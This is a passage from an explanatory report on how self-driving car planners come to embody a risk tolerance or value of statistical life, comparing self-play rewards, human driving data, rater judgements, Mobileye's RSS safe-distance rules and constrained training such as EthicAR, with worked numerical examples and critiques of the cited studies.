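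| Cars in the pair with C below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Relative crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 1 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 3.6 |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 13 |

The penalty, C, clearly affects behaviour at the bottom of its range. But when one car has a very low C, raising the other car's C makes little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one driver can do alone. A car's crash rate therefore depends partly on other cars' penalties, and anyone who inferred its value of life from its crashes would get a different answer in different traffic.

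The penalty for hitting the edge of the road has even less influence. Cars with a very low penalty weight left the road more often, but above 0.25 the rate was flat. Ending the run when a car hits the edge, which happens at weights of 0.5 or more, made no visible difference either. Sisask and colleagues think a small penalty is enough to deter cars from hitting the edge because there is little to gain from it. If a regulator required the Tartu team to double the penalty from 0.5 to 1, the cars would probably drive exactly as before. By contrast, doubling V in the cost function of a hard-coded planner doubles the delay the car will accept for the same reduction in risk.

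In some newer methods, the collision penalty affects the car's driving only indirectly. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train a teacher policy through self-play with random reward weights. They then train a second network to copy the teacher's path from simplified camera views, and adapt it to real camera images. The second network never receives the reward, so if it copies the teacher badly near cyclists, it may pass them too closely even though the collision penalty is correct.

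It is therefore misleading to call these cars "self-taught". People chose the penalties, the range of random weights, the length of the red lights and the paths of the pedestrians. All of these choices shaped how the cars drive, although no one chose the risk tolerance that resulted.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

Driving policies that learn only from copies of themselves can develop habits that do not suit human traffic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, note that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might drive backwards or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow's designers discouraged this with many reward terms. Cornelisse and colleagues used a much simpler reward, +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and added a small amount of human driving data.

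They first trained an "anchor" policy to imitate as little as 10 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor:

training loss = self-play loss + λ × (difference from the anchor)

Training tries to minimise this loss, and λ sets the strength of the human influence. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that compares the probabilities the two policies give to each action. Suppose the anchor has a 90 per cent chance of braking and otherwise keeps its speed. A policy that brakes half the time differs from it by 0.37, and one that brakes 10 per cent of the time differs by 1.76. The new policy can still depart from the anchor if doing so earns enough reward.

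Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenes, with the other road users repeating their original movements. Policies trained by self-play alone collided in 2.1 per cent of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the training reduced the rate to 0.7 per cent, and adding three hours reduced it to 0.6 per cent. A leading imitation system, trained on 52 days of recordings with no self-play, collided in 1.6 per cent.

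The crashes were also milder with human data. Serious injury becomes much more likely when a collision changes a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), and the share of at-fault collisions above that level fell from 23 per cent to 2 per cent. However, the car left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenes with 30 minutes of human driving compared with 0.6 per cent for self-play alone.

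The penalty for a collision was 1 point in every version, so the improvement came entirely from the anchor to human data. Much of the improvement involved speed. Because of discounting, a policy gets a higher return by arriving sooner, and the self-play cars reached their destinations in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds. With human data they took 64 steps, kept longer gaps and gave way more often at junctions. Their risk tolerance changed even though the specified trade-off between collisions and progress stayed the same.

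This makes the anchor an important but hard-to-inspect source of the car's values. Cornelisse and colleagues trained it on the paths of the Waymo vehicles that recorded the scenes, so it reflects how those vehicles drove rather than how the average motorist does. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand how the anchor's properties affect the result. *SPACeR* (2025) serves a similar purpose with a large model trained on human driving, whose behaviour would be even harder to trace to particular examples. Recordings also don't show what risks people consider acceptable, only what drivers did, so other researchers train on human judgements of driving.

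Cornelisse and colleagues have not tested their policy with real drivers. In the 200 most difficult scenes, its at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. Some crashes were almost impossible to avoid because a recorded car, which could not react, cut in abruptly.

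## Learning risk tolerance from human drivers and raters

Half an hour of human driving data was enough to change a self-play policy's risk tolerance, and other developers base much more of their cars' risk tolerance on people. Some use records of how people drive, and others ask people to judge what a car should do. The two sources can conflict, because a driver who speeds to work may still want a robot taxi to keep to the speed limit.

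### Copying drivers or inferring their costs

The simplest way to use driving records is imitation, also called behaviour cloning. A network learns to produce the action a human driver took in the same situation. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of this method. Dangerous moments, such as another car cutting in sharply, are rare in the records, so the network gets few examples of how to handle them. Small errors also add up until the car reaches a position that no recorded driver was in.

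Inverse reinforcement learning tries to explain recorded driving by inferring the reward, or cost function, that would make it the best choice. A planner can then apply the inferred cost function on streets that none of the drivers visited.

People do not always take the best path, so a common version assumes only that they choose cheaper paths more often:

probability of a path = e^(−cost of that path) ÷ sum of e^(−cost) over all available paths

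The algorithm adjusts the weights in the cost function until the recorded paths become as probable as possible.

In the earlier example of the parked bus, slowing down costs 0.8 cents of time and cuts the chance of a death by 1.5 in a billion. If 73 per cent of recorded drivers slow down, the formula implies that slowing costs 1 unit less than keeping speed. If other manoeuvres show that drivers count this delay as 2 units, the reduced risk must be worth 3 units to them. Since 2 units equal 0.8 cents, 3 units equal 1.2 cents. The inferred value of life is therefore $0.012 divided by 1.5 in a billion, or $8 million.

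Like any implied value of life, this one depends on how much risk the drivers perceived. If they thought the risk was twice its true level, the value falls to $4 million. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls the inverse problem ill-posed because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a cost function that gives every path the same cost makes any driving optimal.

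The method also assumes that the recorded driving is approximately optimal, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out. A driver who passed the bus quickly while looking at a phone therefore counts as evidence that people place a low value on life. According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), training can also be unstable and needs a lot of data and computing power, and the resulting model may be hard to interpret.

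### Aversion to rare bad outcomes

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that drivers minimise their average cost, but many people will accept a higher average cost to avoid an unlikely disaster. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) presents a version that infers both a driver's cost function and aversion to rare bad outcomes.

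One measure of such aversion is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst outcomes:

CVaR at level α = average cost across the worst α of outcomes

If α is 100 per cent, this is the ordinary average. As α gets smaller, the average covers fewer and worse cases. In a hypothetical example, a driver can follow another car closely or leave a wide gap, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the car ahead will brake hard.

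| | Close gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the car ahead does not brake hard (95%) | 1 | 4 |
| Cost if it does (5%) | 41 | 4 |
| Average cost | 3 | 4 |
| CVaR at 10% | 21 | 4 |

A driver who minimises the average cost follows closely. For the close gap, the worst 10 per cent of outcomes includes all the hard braking, at a cost of 41, and an equal share of uneventful driving, at a cost of 1, so its average cost is (41 + 1) ÷ 2 = 21. A driver who minimises the average cost of the worst 10 per cent leaves the wide gap.

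A driver who cared only about averages would also leave the wide gap if the penalty for hard braking were above 61. The same gap can therefore indicate either a strong aversion to rare events or a high penalty for crashing. A developer who ignores the aversion to rare events will overestimate the penalty for crashing.

In a planner, α also changes how strongly V affects driving. A fatal crash is rare and costly enough to fall within the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, and CVaR at 1 per cent gives those outcomes 100 times their normal weight. If the delay from slowing down is certain, a planner with V at $14.2 million and α at 1 per cent would slow down as readily as one that minimises expected cost with V at $1.42 billion. A regulator who knew V but not α would therefore badly misjudge how cautious the car is.

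Singh and colleagues tested their method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each tried to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead randomly carried on, accelerated, slowed down or changed lanes. The researchers fitted a model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute. Some participants stayed very close, while one stayed about six car lengths back. For that cautious driver, the risk-sensitive model's predictions were about 22 per cent better than those of a model that assumed the driver aimed for the best average outcome.

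According to the fitted model, the cautious driver acted as if the car ahead had a 50 to 85 per cent chance of slowing down each time, when the true figure was 30 per cent. But Singh and colleagues had not told participants the probabilities, so the driver may have overestimated the chance. Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, and the cost function covered distance, speed and smoothness but not injury. The experiment therefore shows that people differ in caution, but not what value they place on a life.

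Researchers can also build this aversion into a policy. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the car ahead had a 0.2 per cent chance of an emergency stop at each of 20 moments in a run, so about 4 per cent of runs included one. A policy trained on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst runs, kept a safer distance and used the accelerator and brake less.

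### Planners trained on recorded traffic

In *Hierarchical Learned Risk-Aware Planning Framework for Human Driving Modeling*, Ludlow, Lyu and Dolan (2024) combined driving records with a hand-set limit on risk to create realistic human drivers for simulators that test self-driving software. Their planner gives each point on a highway a risk score that rises with the speed and closeness of other vehicles, then looks for the path with the lowest total score. The score measures exposure to traffic, not the chance or severity of an injury.

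The learned part comes from recordings of about 4,500 cars on two American highways. Ludlow and colleagues calculated the average risk score for drivers in each lane at different speeds. In the middle lane, it was 0.486 at the average speed, 0.517 at one standard deviation slower and 0.507 at one standard deviation faster. The planner adds these differences to its cost function, so matching the surrounding traffic gives a lower total, even if most drivers in the lane are speeding.

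The simulated driver learns from the records how to fit in with traffic, but a person sets the maximum risk it will accept. The planner leaves out any point whose score exceeds this threshold. Raising the threshold makes the driver weave through dense traffic. Ludlow and colleagues used separate settings for conservative, normal and aggressive drivers, and the planner correctly predicted 81 per cent of about 1,000 lane changes.

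TreeIRL, a more recent planner from the self-driving company Motional, learns from 1,360 hours of expert driving. A search program proposes up to 100 paths, and a network trained by inverse reinforcement learning picks the most human-like one. The network learns to give the highest score to the path closest to the one the expert took, and it does not score harm separately.

The search program does have such numbers. The penalty for a collision at a closing speed of 10 m/s is 10 × 10² = 1,000 points, while the penalty for driving 10 m/s below the speed limit is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point per half-second. Leaving out smaller terms, one such collision counts as much as about eight minutes of driving that slowly. The search also treats its most likely prediction as certain. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a van will cut in, the search leaves out the penalty for hitting it, so part of the car's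 risk tolerance comes from this simplification rather than from any weight or driver.

Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with an earlier planner on public roads in Las Vegas. The earlier planner used the same kind of learned scorer but a simpler way of proposing paths. Safety drivers took over from the earlier planner 45 times in 64 miles and from TreeIRL 15 times in 268 miles. The earlier planner often slowed too little when another car cut in, which fits the concern that driving records contain too few dangerous moments. However, the safety drivers decided for themselves when to take over, and simulations showed that many of the takeovers had not prevented a crash.

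*Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses takeovers as training data, treating the car's driving in the six seconds before each one as an example of what to avoid. A policy trained this way learns how much risk the person behind the wheel will tolerate, so a nervous safety driver will produce a more cautious car than a relaxed driver will.

Driving records also show only the path the driver took, not how much worse the alternatives were. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) uses an automatic evaluator to score alternative paths on six components and combine the scores into a total. This gives the policy many more examples of bad driving, but the evaluator's designers now decide how much each fault counts.

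### What value of life would a car inherit?

American speed limits give a rough idea of the value of life that a policy might learn from drivers. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that the higher limit increased speeds by about 3.5 per cent and fatality rates by about 35 per cent. The 21 states they studied saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each additional death. They valued that time at the average wage, which was $12.33 an hour in 1997 dollars:

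125,000 hours × $12.33 = $1.54 million per death

A state would raise its speed limit only if it valued the time saved more than the lives lost, so the estimate is an upper bound on the value of a statistical life (VSL) behind the decision. The sampling error may be about a third of the estimate.

Prices doubled between 1997 and 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*, so the estimate is worth about $3.1 million in 2025 dollars. That is close to the British official figure but only about a fifth of the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the US figure has also risen with real incomes. The gap would still affect how a car drives, because a car using the speed-limit value, like the planner using the British figure, would not slow down for the parked bus.

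A policy trained on driving records may not learn this value. The estimate comes from state legislators' decisions about speed limits on rural highways, where most of the people at risk are in vehicles, whereas a driver passing a bus mainly endangers someone else. A companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004), defends the assumption that legislators understood the trade-off and reflected the wishes of typical voters. A widely circulated report had described the effects of higher limits, and none of the states reversed its decision. The paper's state estimates range from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, although chance alone could explain the differences.

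The companion paper also shows how inferring values from driving records can go wrong. When Ashenfelter and Greenstone related speeds to deaths without using the change in the law, they got values between −$10,000 and $40,000 per life. People slow down when a road is dangerous, for example in bad weather, and this hides the deaths that speed causes. Inverse reinforcement learning could make a similar mistake. If the records omit ice on the road, the algorithm may treat drivers' caution as random variation and underestimate how much they care about danger.

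### What people say a car should do

Researchers can ask people about their values directly instead of inferring them from how they drive. The largest attempt was the Moral Machine, a website run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and asked them to choose between two outcomes. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which differed in features such as the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

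Worldwide, participants preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for saving the young was weaker in East Asian and Islamic countries, and participants in poorer countries were more willing to spare people crossing illegally. Like other trolley dilemmas, these scenarios do not show how long a car should wait to avoid a small risk.

*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) used dilemmas with probabilities of harm instead of certain death. Participants programmed a car either to swerve into a wall, putting themselves at risk as the driver, or to continue towards five pedestrians. In one experiment, 111 people chose how high the risk to the pedestrians had to be before the car would swerve. They set a higher threshold when their own risk was higher, but the threshold rose by less than their own risk did.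 Someone who counted all six people equally would set the threshold at a fifth of the driver's risk. In another experiment, participants were more likely to protect the pedestrians if they believed other drivers were doing so. A policy trained on such answers would therefore depend partly on what participants believed about other drivers.

Waymo asks trained raters to judge more realistic driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 4,021 unusual scenes, such as a cyclist losing control nearby. For some of these scenes, raters scored three possible paths. Each path started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 if it was unsafe, broke the law or reacted too late, and 1 if it braked needlessly or made poor progress.

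These instructions hard-code an exchange rate in which one safety fault counts as much as two cases of needless braking. Raters deduct the same 2 points for a collision as for a near miss. A path with a single safety fault would therefore keep 8 points, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults, which may correct some of these cases, but the written rule does not specify how much more.

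Waymo scores a new path by how close it is to the rated ones and raises any score below 4 to 4, so a path that raters gave 0 counts the same as one they gave 4. One research team used this score as the reward for training its policy, Poutine, which scored higher than the other methods Xu and colleagues describe. A reward that keeps the minimum of 4 does not train a policy to choose a poor path over a disastrous one.

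### The Ethical Decision Head

Developers can also train a policy on human judgements of emergencies. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Ethical Decision Head* for crashes that braking cannot prevent. Their system takes over from the rest of the car's software and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. In each scenario, the "utilitarian" label marks the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians.

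Two raters from a college population, neither with any training in ethics, compared pairs of manoeuvres and chose the more ethical one. A preference model converted their choices into scores:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(score of B − score of A)]

If A scores 1 point more than B, the model expects raters to prefer it 73 per cent of the time. With two options, this is the same formula as in inverse reinforcement learning. The policy then trained on a combined reward:

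reward = 0.3 × basic safety term + 0.7 × score learned from the raters

Mbrice and colleagues chose the weights by hand, 0.3 for the safety terms and 0.7 for the learned score, so that the raters' preferences would dominate. The software limits the learned score to between −3 and 3, so after weighting it can separate two actions by at most 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points. To outweigh that, the two actions' safety terms would have to differ by more than 14 points before weighting. With different weights, the same raters' preferences could produce a different policy.

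After training, the policy agreed with the casualty-minimising label in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. In about half of all scenarios, it chose self-sacrifice instead, as the raters had preferred. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the policy faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it". When they replaced the human feedback with a written reward, agreement with the label peaked at 90.3 per cent.

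The evidence for their conclusion is weak. Agreement of 42.5 per cent means 17 scenarios out of 40, and with so few scenarios the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 58 per cent. That range includes the 33 per cent expected from random choices and the 50 per cent expected from a policy that always swerves left. The 90.3 per cent is not directly comparable, because it is the best result during training and cannot be a share of 40 scenarios. (36 correct answers would be 90 per cent and 37 would be 92.5.)

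The policy also never swerved left, the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios, though it did swerve right. A preference for self-sacrifice or for doing nothing would not explain why it avoided only one direction, so a training fault is at least as likely. Mbrice and colleagues report that the preference model overfitted to noise in the raters' choices, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy learned those choices faithfully.

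Even if training had worked perfectly, two raters could not show what people in general prefer. If one of them had an unusual dislike of swerving, about half the data would reflect it. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they kept no statistics on how consistently people applied the rules behind the labels. The study shows that training a policy on human preferences can produce behaviour that contradicts a written rule, but not whose values caused the difference.

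### Should cars learn their values from people?

The main argument for using human data is that people cannot state their values exactly. Mbrice and colleagues point out that a rule like "minimise casualties" is easy to write but leaves out the context and duties that people consider. Few drivers could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid a 1-in-a-billion risk of death, but most can tell when a car passes a cyclist too closely. Cars can also learn courtesy from human data, whereas the self-play policies in Tartu failed to learn it.

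This argument is weaker for rare dangers. A driver can pass a parked bus thousands of times without anyone stepping out, and may conclude that slowing down is unnecessary. A rater watching a recording cannot tell a risk of 1 in a billion from a risk of 3 in a billion. People therefore have the least experience of the risks where the value of life matters most, while crash statistics can measure those risks across millions of journeys.

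Raters are also inconsistent. The cars people approve of differ from the cars they would buy, so their answers depend on whether they imagine themselves as citizens or as customers. More raters would reduce random disagreement but not a bias that most of them share. Detailed instructions like Waymo's would make ratings more uniform, but the policy would then learn partly from the instructions, and the people who wrote them would have set the exchange rate.

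Another objection is that the average driver speeds, follows too closely and looks at a phone. Developers can use only expert drivers, as Motional did, or add a fixed limit on risk, as Ludlow and colleagues did. Both remedies replace the average driver's risk tolerance with one the developer prefers. That may well produce a safer car, but the developer can no longer defend the car's behavior by saying it just reflects how people drive.

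The hardest objection to answer is that nobody chose the learned risk tolerance. The recorded drivers never agreed to set a value of life for other people's cars, and a rater who compares two paths does not know how a later algorithm will use the answer. Developers do choose the drivers, the raters and the weights, so it is reasonable to ask them to justify those choices. They could also measure the finished policy's implied values of life in simulation, where the risks are known, and compare them with an official figure before the car goes on sale. If the implied value were $3 million, the company would have to decide whether to accept it, as it would if an engineer had hard-coded that number.

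## Learned planners with fixed safety limits

A developer who distrusts a learned risk tolerance can limit it. One way is to have a trained policy propose how to drive and run fixed checks on each proposal while the car is on the road. Another is to cap risk during training, so the policy learns to stay below the cap. In both designs, people set the limit and training determines how the car drives within it.

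### Mobileye's following distance

Mobileye, which supplies self-driving technology to carmakers, developed a set of fixed checks called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. RSS has five rules. The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where it cannot see well, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

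Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin their case for fixed rules with the difficulty of testing. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. A company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to check that, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Even then, a car that caused one fatal accident per billion hours would have a 37 per cent chance of finishing a billion-hour test without any. A mathematical proof avoids this problem because it covers every path that passes the safety check, however the policy produced it.

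The first rule shows how the proof works. It sets a minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

safe gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_r and v_f | The speeds of the rear car and the front car |
| ρ | The rear car's response time |
| a | The most the rear car might accelerate during its response time |
| b_r | The least the rear car will brake after that |
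| b_f | The most the front car might brake |

The first three parts add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 3 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car may brake at 8 m/s². During its response time the rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.4 metres by accelerating. It is then travelling at 21.5 m/s and needs 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

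Whenever the gap is too small, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. It may keep accelerating at up to a until the response time ends, but must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped too close to the car in front, it must not start moving. A car that starts with a safe gap and always responds this way will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_f.

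### Risk tolerance in the assumptions

The formula contains no value of life and no probability of a crash, but someone still has to choose its inputs. If the designers assume that the front car will never brake harder than 6 m/s², its stopping distance grows to 33.3 metres and the safe gap falls to about 35 metres. The other inputs matter at least as much:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
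| None | 43 m |
| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| The rear car does not accelerate while responding | 35 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 68 m |

Assuming that the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s², instead of 8, saves time but adds risk. If every car is five metres long, a lane of traffic at this speed can carry about 1,810 cars an hour with the shorter gap and 1,490 with the longer one. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car follows the formula's worst case, the rear car will hit it at 29 km/h.

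Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues openly describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. They point out that a car prepared for the vehicle ahead to stop instantly would have to treat every moving vehicle as if it were standing still. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, uses the example of a race car to make the same point. A self-driving car that always allowed for the best brakes in the world would leave gaps long enough to slow traffic and annoy other drivers. Weast, who worked for Mobileye's parent company Intel, therefore wants designers to assume only what is reasonable and foreseeable, and to adjust the assumptions to local expectations.

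A limit of this kind implies a value of life that depends on how hard the front car brakes. The first rule requires the rear car to be able to stop in time if the front car brakes at 6 m/s² or less, whatever the delay, as if V were infinite, but requires no extra room for harder braking, as if V were zero. The fifth rule softens this a little by requiring the car to swerve or brake harder if that would avoid the crash safely. In the example, braking at 4.7 m/s² instead of 4 would be enough. The formula also has no term for harm, so with the same inputs a car would leave the same gap behind a motorcyclist as behind a lorry.

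The fourth rule depends even more on what counts as reasonable. In a simplified example, a car is passing a parked bus, and a pedestrian could step out two metres from the car's path. The car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, brakes at 8 m/s² and must stop before the pedestrian reaches its path. If the designers assume that people walk out at 1.5 m/s, the car can pass at up to 24 km/h. If they assume a jog of 2.5 m/s, the limit falls to 9 km/h. If they allow for a child running at 4 m/s, the car cannot pass at all. None of these assumptions is absurd, and the choice between them affects the child's safety more than most of the penalties in a cost function do.

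### Who sets the assumptions?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should fix the inputs, because those inputs determine what any driver, human or robotic, may expect of others. Fixed inputs have an advantage over a trained policy because a regulator can read b_f, compare it with measurements of real braking and order a company to change it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, lists traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications as the factors that determine the values. Hasuo also describes the rear car's braking rate as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so the size of the gap depends partly on passengers' comfort.

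In an interview for Berk's *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (2024), Shalev-Shwartz said that the trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions around autonomous vehicles". The software could be tuned to local driving habits, but he thought regulators should decide whether they like how people in their city drive. He also said that a sports car could drive more aggressively and a minivan could put the most emphasis on safety. People can't choose which car is behind them, and if the two cars used different inputs to the formula, those in front of the sports car would get less room than those in front of the minivan.

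The rules also concern blame, which is narrower than risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a car that never causes an accident, and under the first rule a rear-end crash is normally the fault of the driver behind. Suppose another driver moves into the lane 30 metres ahead at the same speed. Because this is less than the 43-metre gap, the car must start braking at 4 m/s² or harder within half a second, even if someone is close behind. Weast writes that needless braking will not cause a crash "so long as other drivers are maintaining safe distances". Uber's record of rear-end crashes suggests that many drivers do not maintain them.

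The proof also assumes that the car has accurate measurements of every object's position and speed. Weast thinks RSS can help when software keeps reclassifying an object, as Uber's did, because the designers can use worst-case inputs for any object. But Uber's software also discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and without them the check would have had no reliable speed for her.

To make such failures rare, Weast proposes two separate sensing systems, one using cameras and the other radar and laser scanners. If each fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, Weast calculates that both will fail together once in 100 million hours. This holds only if the failures are independent. If one failure in 1,000 had a cause that disabled both systems, such as very heavy rain, they would fail together about once in 10 million hours.

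### A limit on risk during training

RSS checks a car's behaviour on the road, while *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) builds a limit into the training of its policy, EthicAR. The policy picks a target speed and a position in the lane, and conventional software turns these into a smooth path. It earns rewards for making progress and keeping to a desired speed. Arriving earns 25 points, hitting a vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as leaving the road.

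Separately from the reward, Li and Okhrin calculate a risk cost. In "ethical" mode it combines three of the Munich planner's principles with equal weights: total risk, equality and the worst case. In "selfish" mode it counts only the risk to the self-driving car. Training then tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average risk cost of a trip, discounted over time, below a limit η:

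training objective = expected reward − λ × (expected risk cost − η)

A constraint differs from an ordinary penalty in how the multiplier λ is set. If an engineer chooses λ directly, as with a penalty, nobody knows how much risk the policy will take until training is over. With a constraint, the engineer chooses the limit η instead, and an algorithm raises λ while the policy is over the limit and lowers it when the policy is under.

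Suppose a policy could learn one of three driving styles, and an engineer sets a fixed penalty of 8 points per unit of risk.

| Style | Reward | Risk cost | Score with the penalty | Score if all rewards double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 1.2 | 20.4 | 50.4 |
| Moderate | 27 | 0.6 | 22.2 | 49.2 |
| Slow | 20 | 0.3 | 17.6 | 37.6 |

With a fixed penalty, the policy learns the moderate style under the original rewards, but it learns the fast style if the company later doubles the rewards to make its cars more punctual. With a limit of 0.6, the policy learns the moderate style in both cases, because λ rises to offset the larger rewards.

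The final value of λ is an exchange rate between reward and risk, so a company that published it would show how much reward its policy gave up for the last unit of safety. With the original rewards in the example, any λ between 5 and about 23 leads to the moderate style. If the policy is comfortably within its budget, λ falls to zero, and training then discourages risk only through the collision penalties in the reward.

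A limit on average risk per trip still permits some dangerous trips. A policy with a risk cost of 0.3 on nine trips and 3.3 on the tenth would meet a limit of 0.6. The limit also applies only during training, so nothing in the trained weights stops a particular manoeuvre the way an RSS check would.

### How well did the limit work?

Li and Okhrin trained each policy in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo recorded in six American cities. Training lasted 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 42 hours of simulated driving. Because dangerous moments were rare, Li and Okhrin made the algorithm replay them more often. They also gave each policy a memory of recent events. They tried limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0, then tested the policies on 75 scenes not used in training.

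They report risk for the self-driving car and for all other road users together, without separating pedestrians, cyclists and people in vehicles. These are the averages with the limit at 0.6:

| How risk entered the training | Risk to the self-driving car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalties only ("standard" mode) | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Extra penalty, selfish | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Extra penalty, ethical | 0.045 | 0.158 |
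| Limit, selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Limit, ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical policy with a limit exposed others to 55 per cent less risk than the ethical policy with a penalty, and 82 per cent less than the standard one. All the policies earned similar rewards by the end of training, so the extra caution apparently reduced progress only slightly. In one scene, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard policy tried to overtake through a narrow gap, while EthicAR stayed behind. In another, a vehicle pulled out from a side road although the self-driving car had the right of way. The standard policy hit the vehicle, but EthicAR let it in.

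The ethical limit does not account for all of the improvement. Li and Okhrin also trained two simpler versions under the same limit, one without the extra replay of dangerous moments and one without the memory. These versions' risks to others were 0.165 and 0.213, no better than with a penalty. In training with the limit at 1.0, neither version reliably stayed within it, so setting a limit does not guarantee that the policy will learn to stay within it. The comparison with the penalty is incomplete, because Li and Okhrin tried three limits but only one set of penalty weights. A larger penalty might have done as well as the limit.

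Tightening the limit consistently lowered the risk to others only in ethical mode, where it fell from 0.099 to 0.088 and then to 0.071. Li and Okhrin say this risk also fell in selfish mode, but by their figures it rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099. In selfish mode, the limit applied only to the car's own risk, which was lowest when the limit was loosest.

They also point out that the ethical car was safer for its own passengers than the selfish one, and conclude that cooperation benefits everyone. That may be true, since avoiding a crash with someone else also protects the car's own passengers. But the ethical car was safer at only two of the three limits, and the limits were not equally strict for both modes, because a limit of 0.6 applied to the sum of three principles in one and to a single car's risk in the other. Training also gave a selfish policy little incentive to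 lower its risk further once it was within its limit.

A regulator could not easily use these units. Taken literally, a score of 0.398 on the Munich scale would mean about a 40 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone. Li and Okhrin's collision probabilities measure how close the car comes to another road user's predicted position. The scores can be used to rank policies, but nobody could derive a limit of 0.6 from an official value of life. As in the Munich tests, Li and Okhrin used the same risk model to guide the driving and to evaluate the results.

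### Fixed checks on a self-driving truck

The truck software company Plus (PlusAI) combines self-play with checks that run on the road. According to its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the system learned from more than 7 million miles of expert driving and from simulated traffic. To create more conflicts, the company might make 60 per cent of the simulated drivers change lanes at once.

PlusAI's learned planner proposes several paths. A separate layer named Guardrails screens them with collision checks and "other fundamental constraints", and the truck takes the best path that passes. PlusAI says its driving is moving beyond human capability, but concedes that even the smartest learning system "isn't a safety case on its own".

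This is the company's own description of its product, and it includes no crash rates to support the second statement. It also omits the details that matter most here: the other constraints, the margin a path needs to pass the collision check, and what the truck does if every path fails. Because the checks are hard-coded, Plus's engineers can presumably read them. But unlike Mobileye, which published its formula, Plus tells outsiders only that the checks exist.

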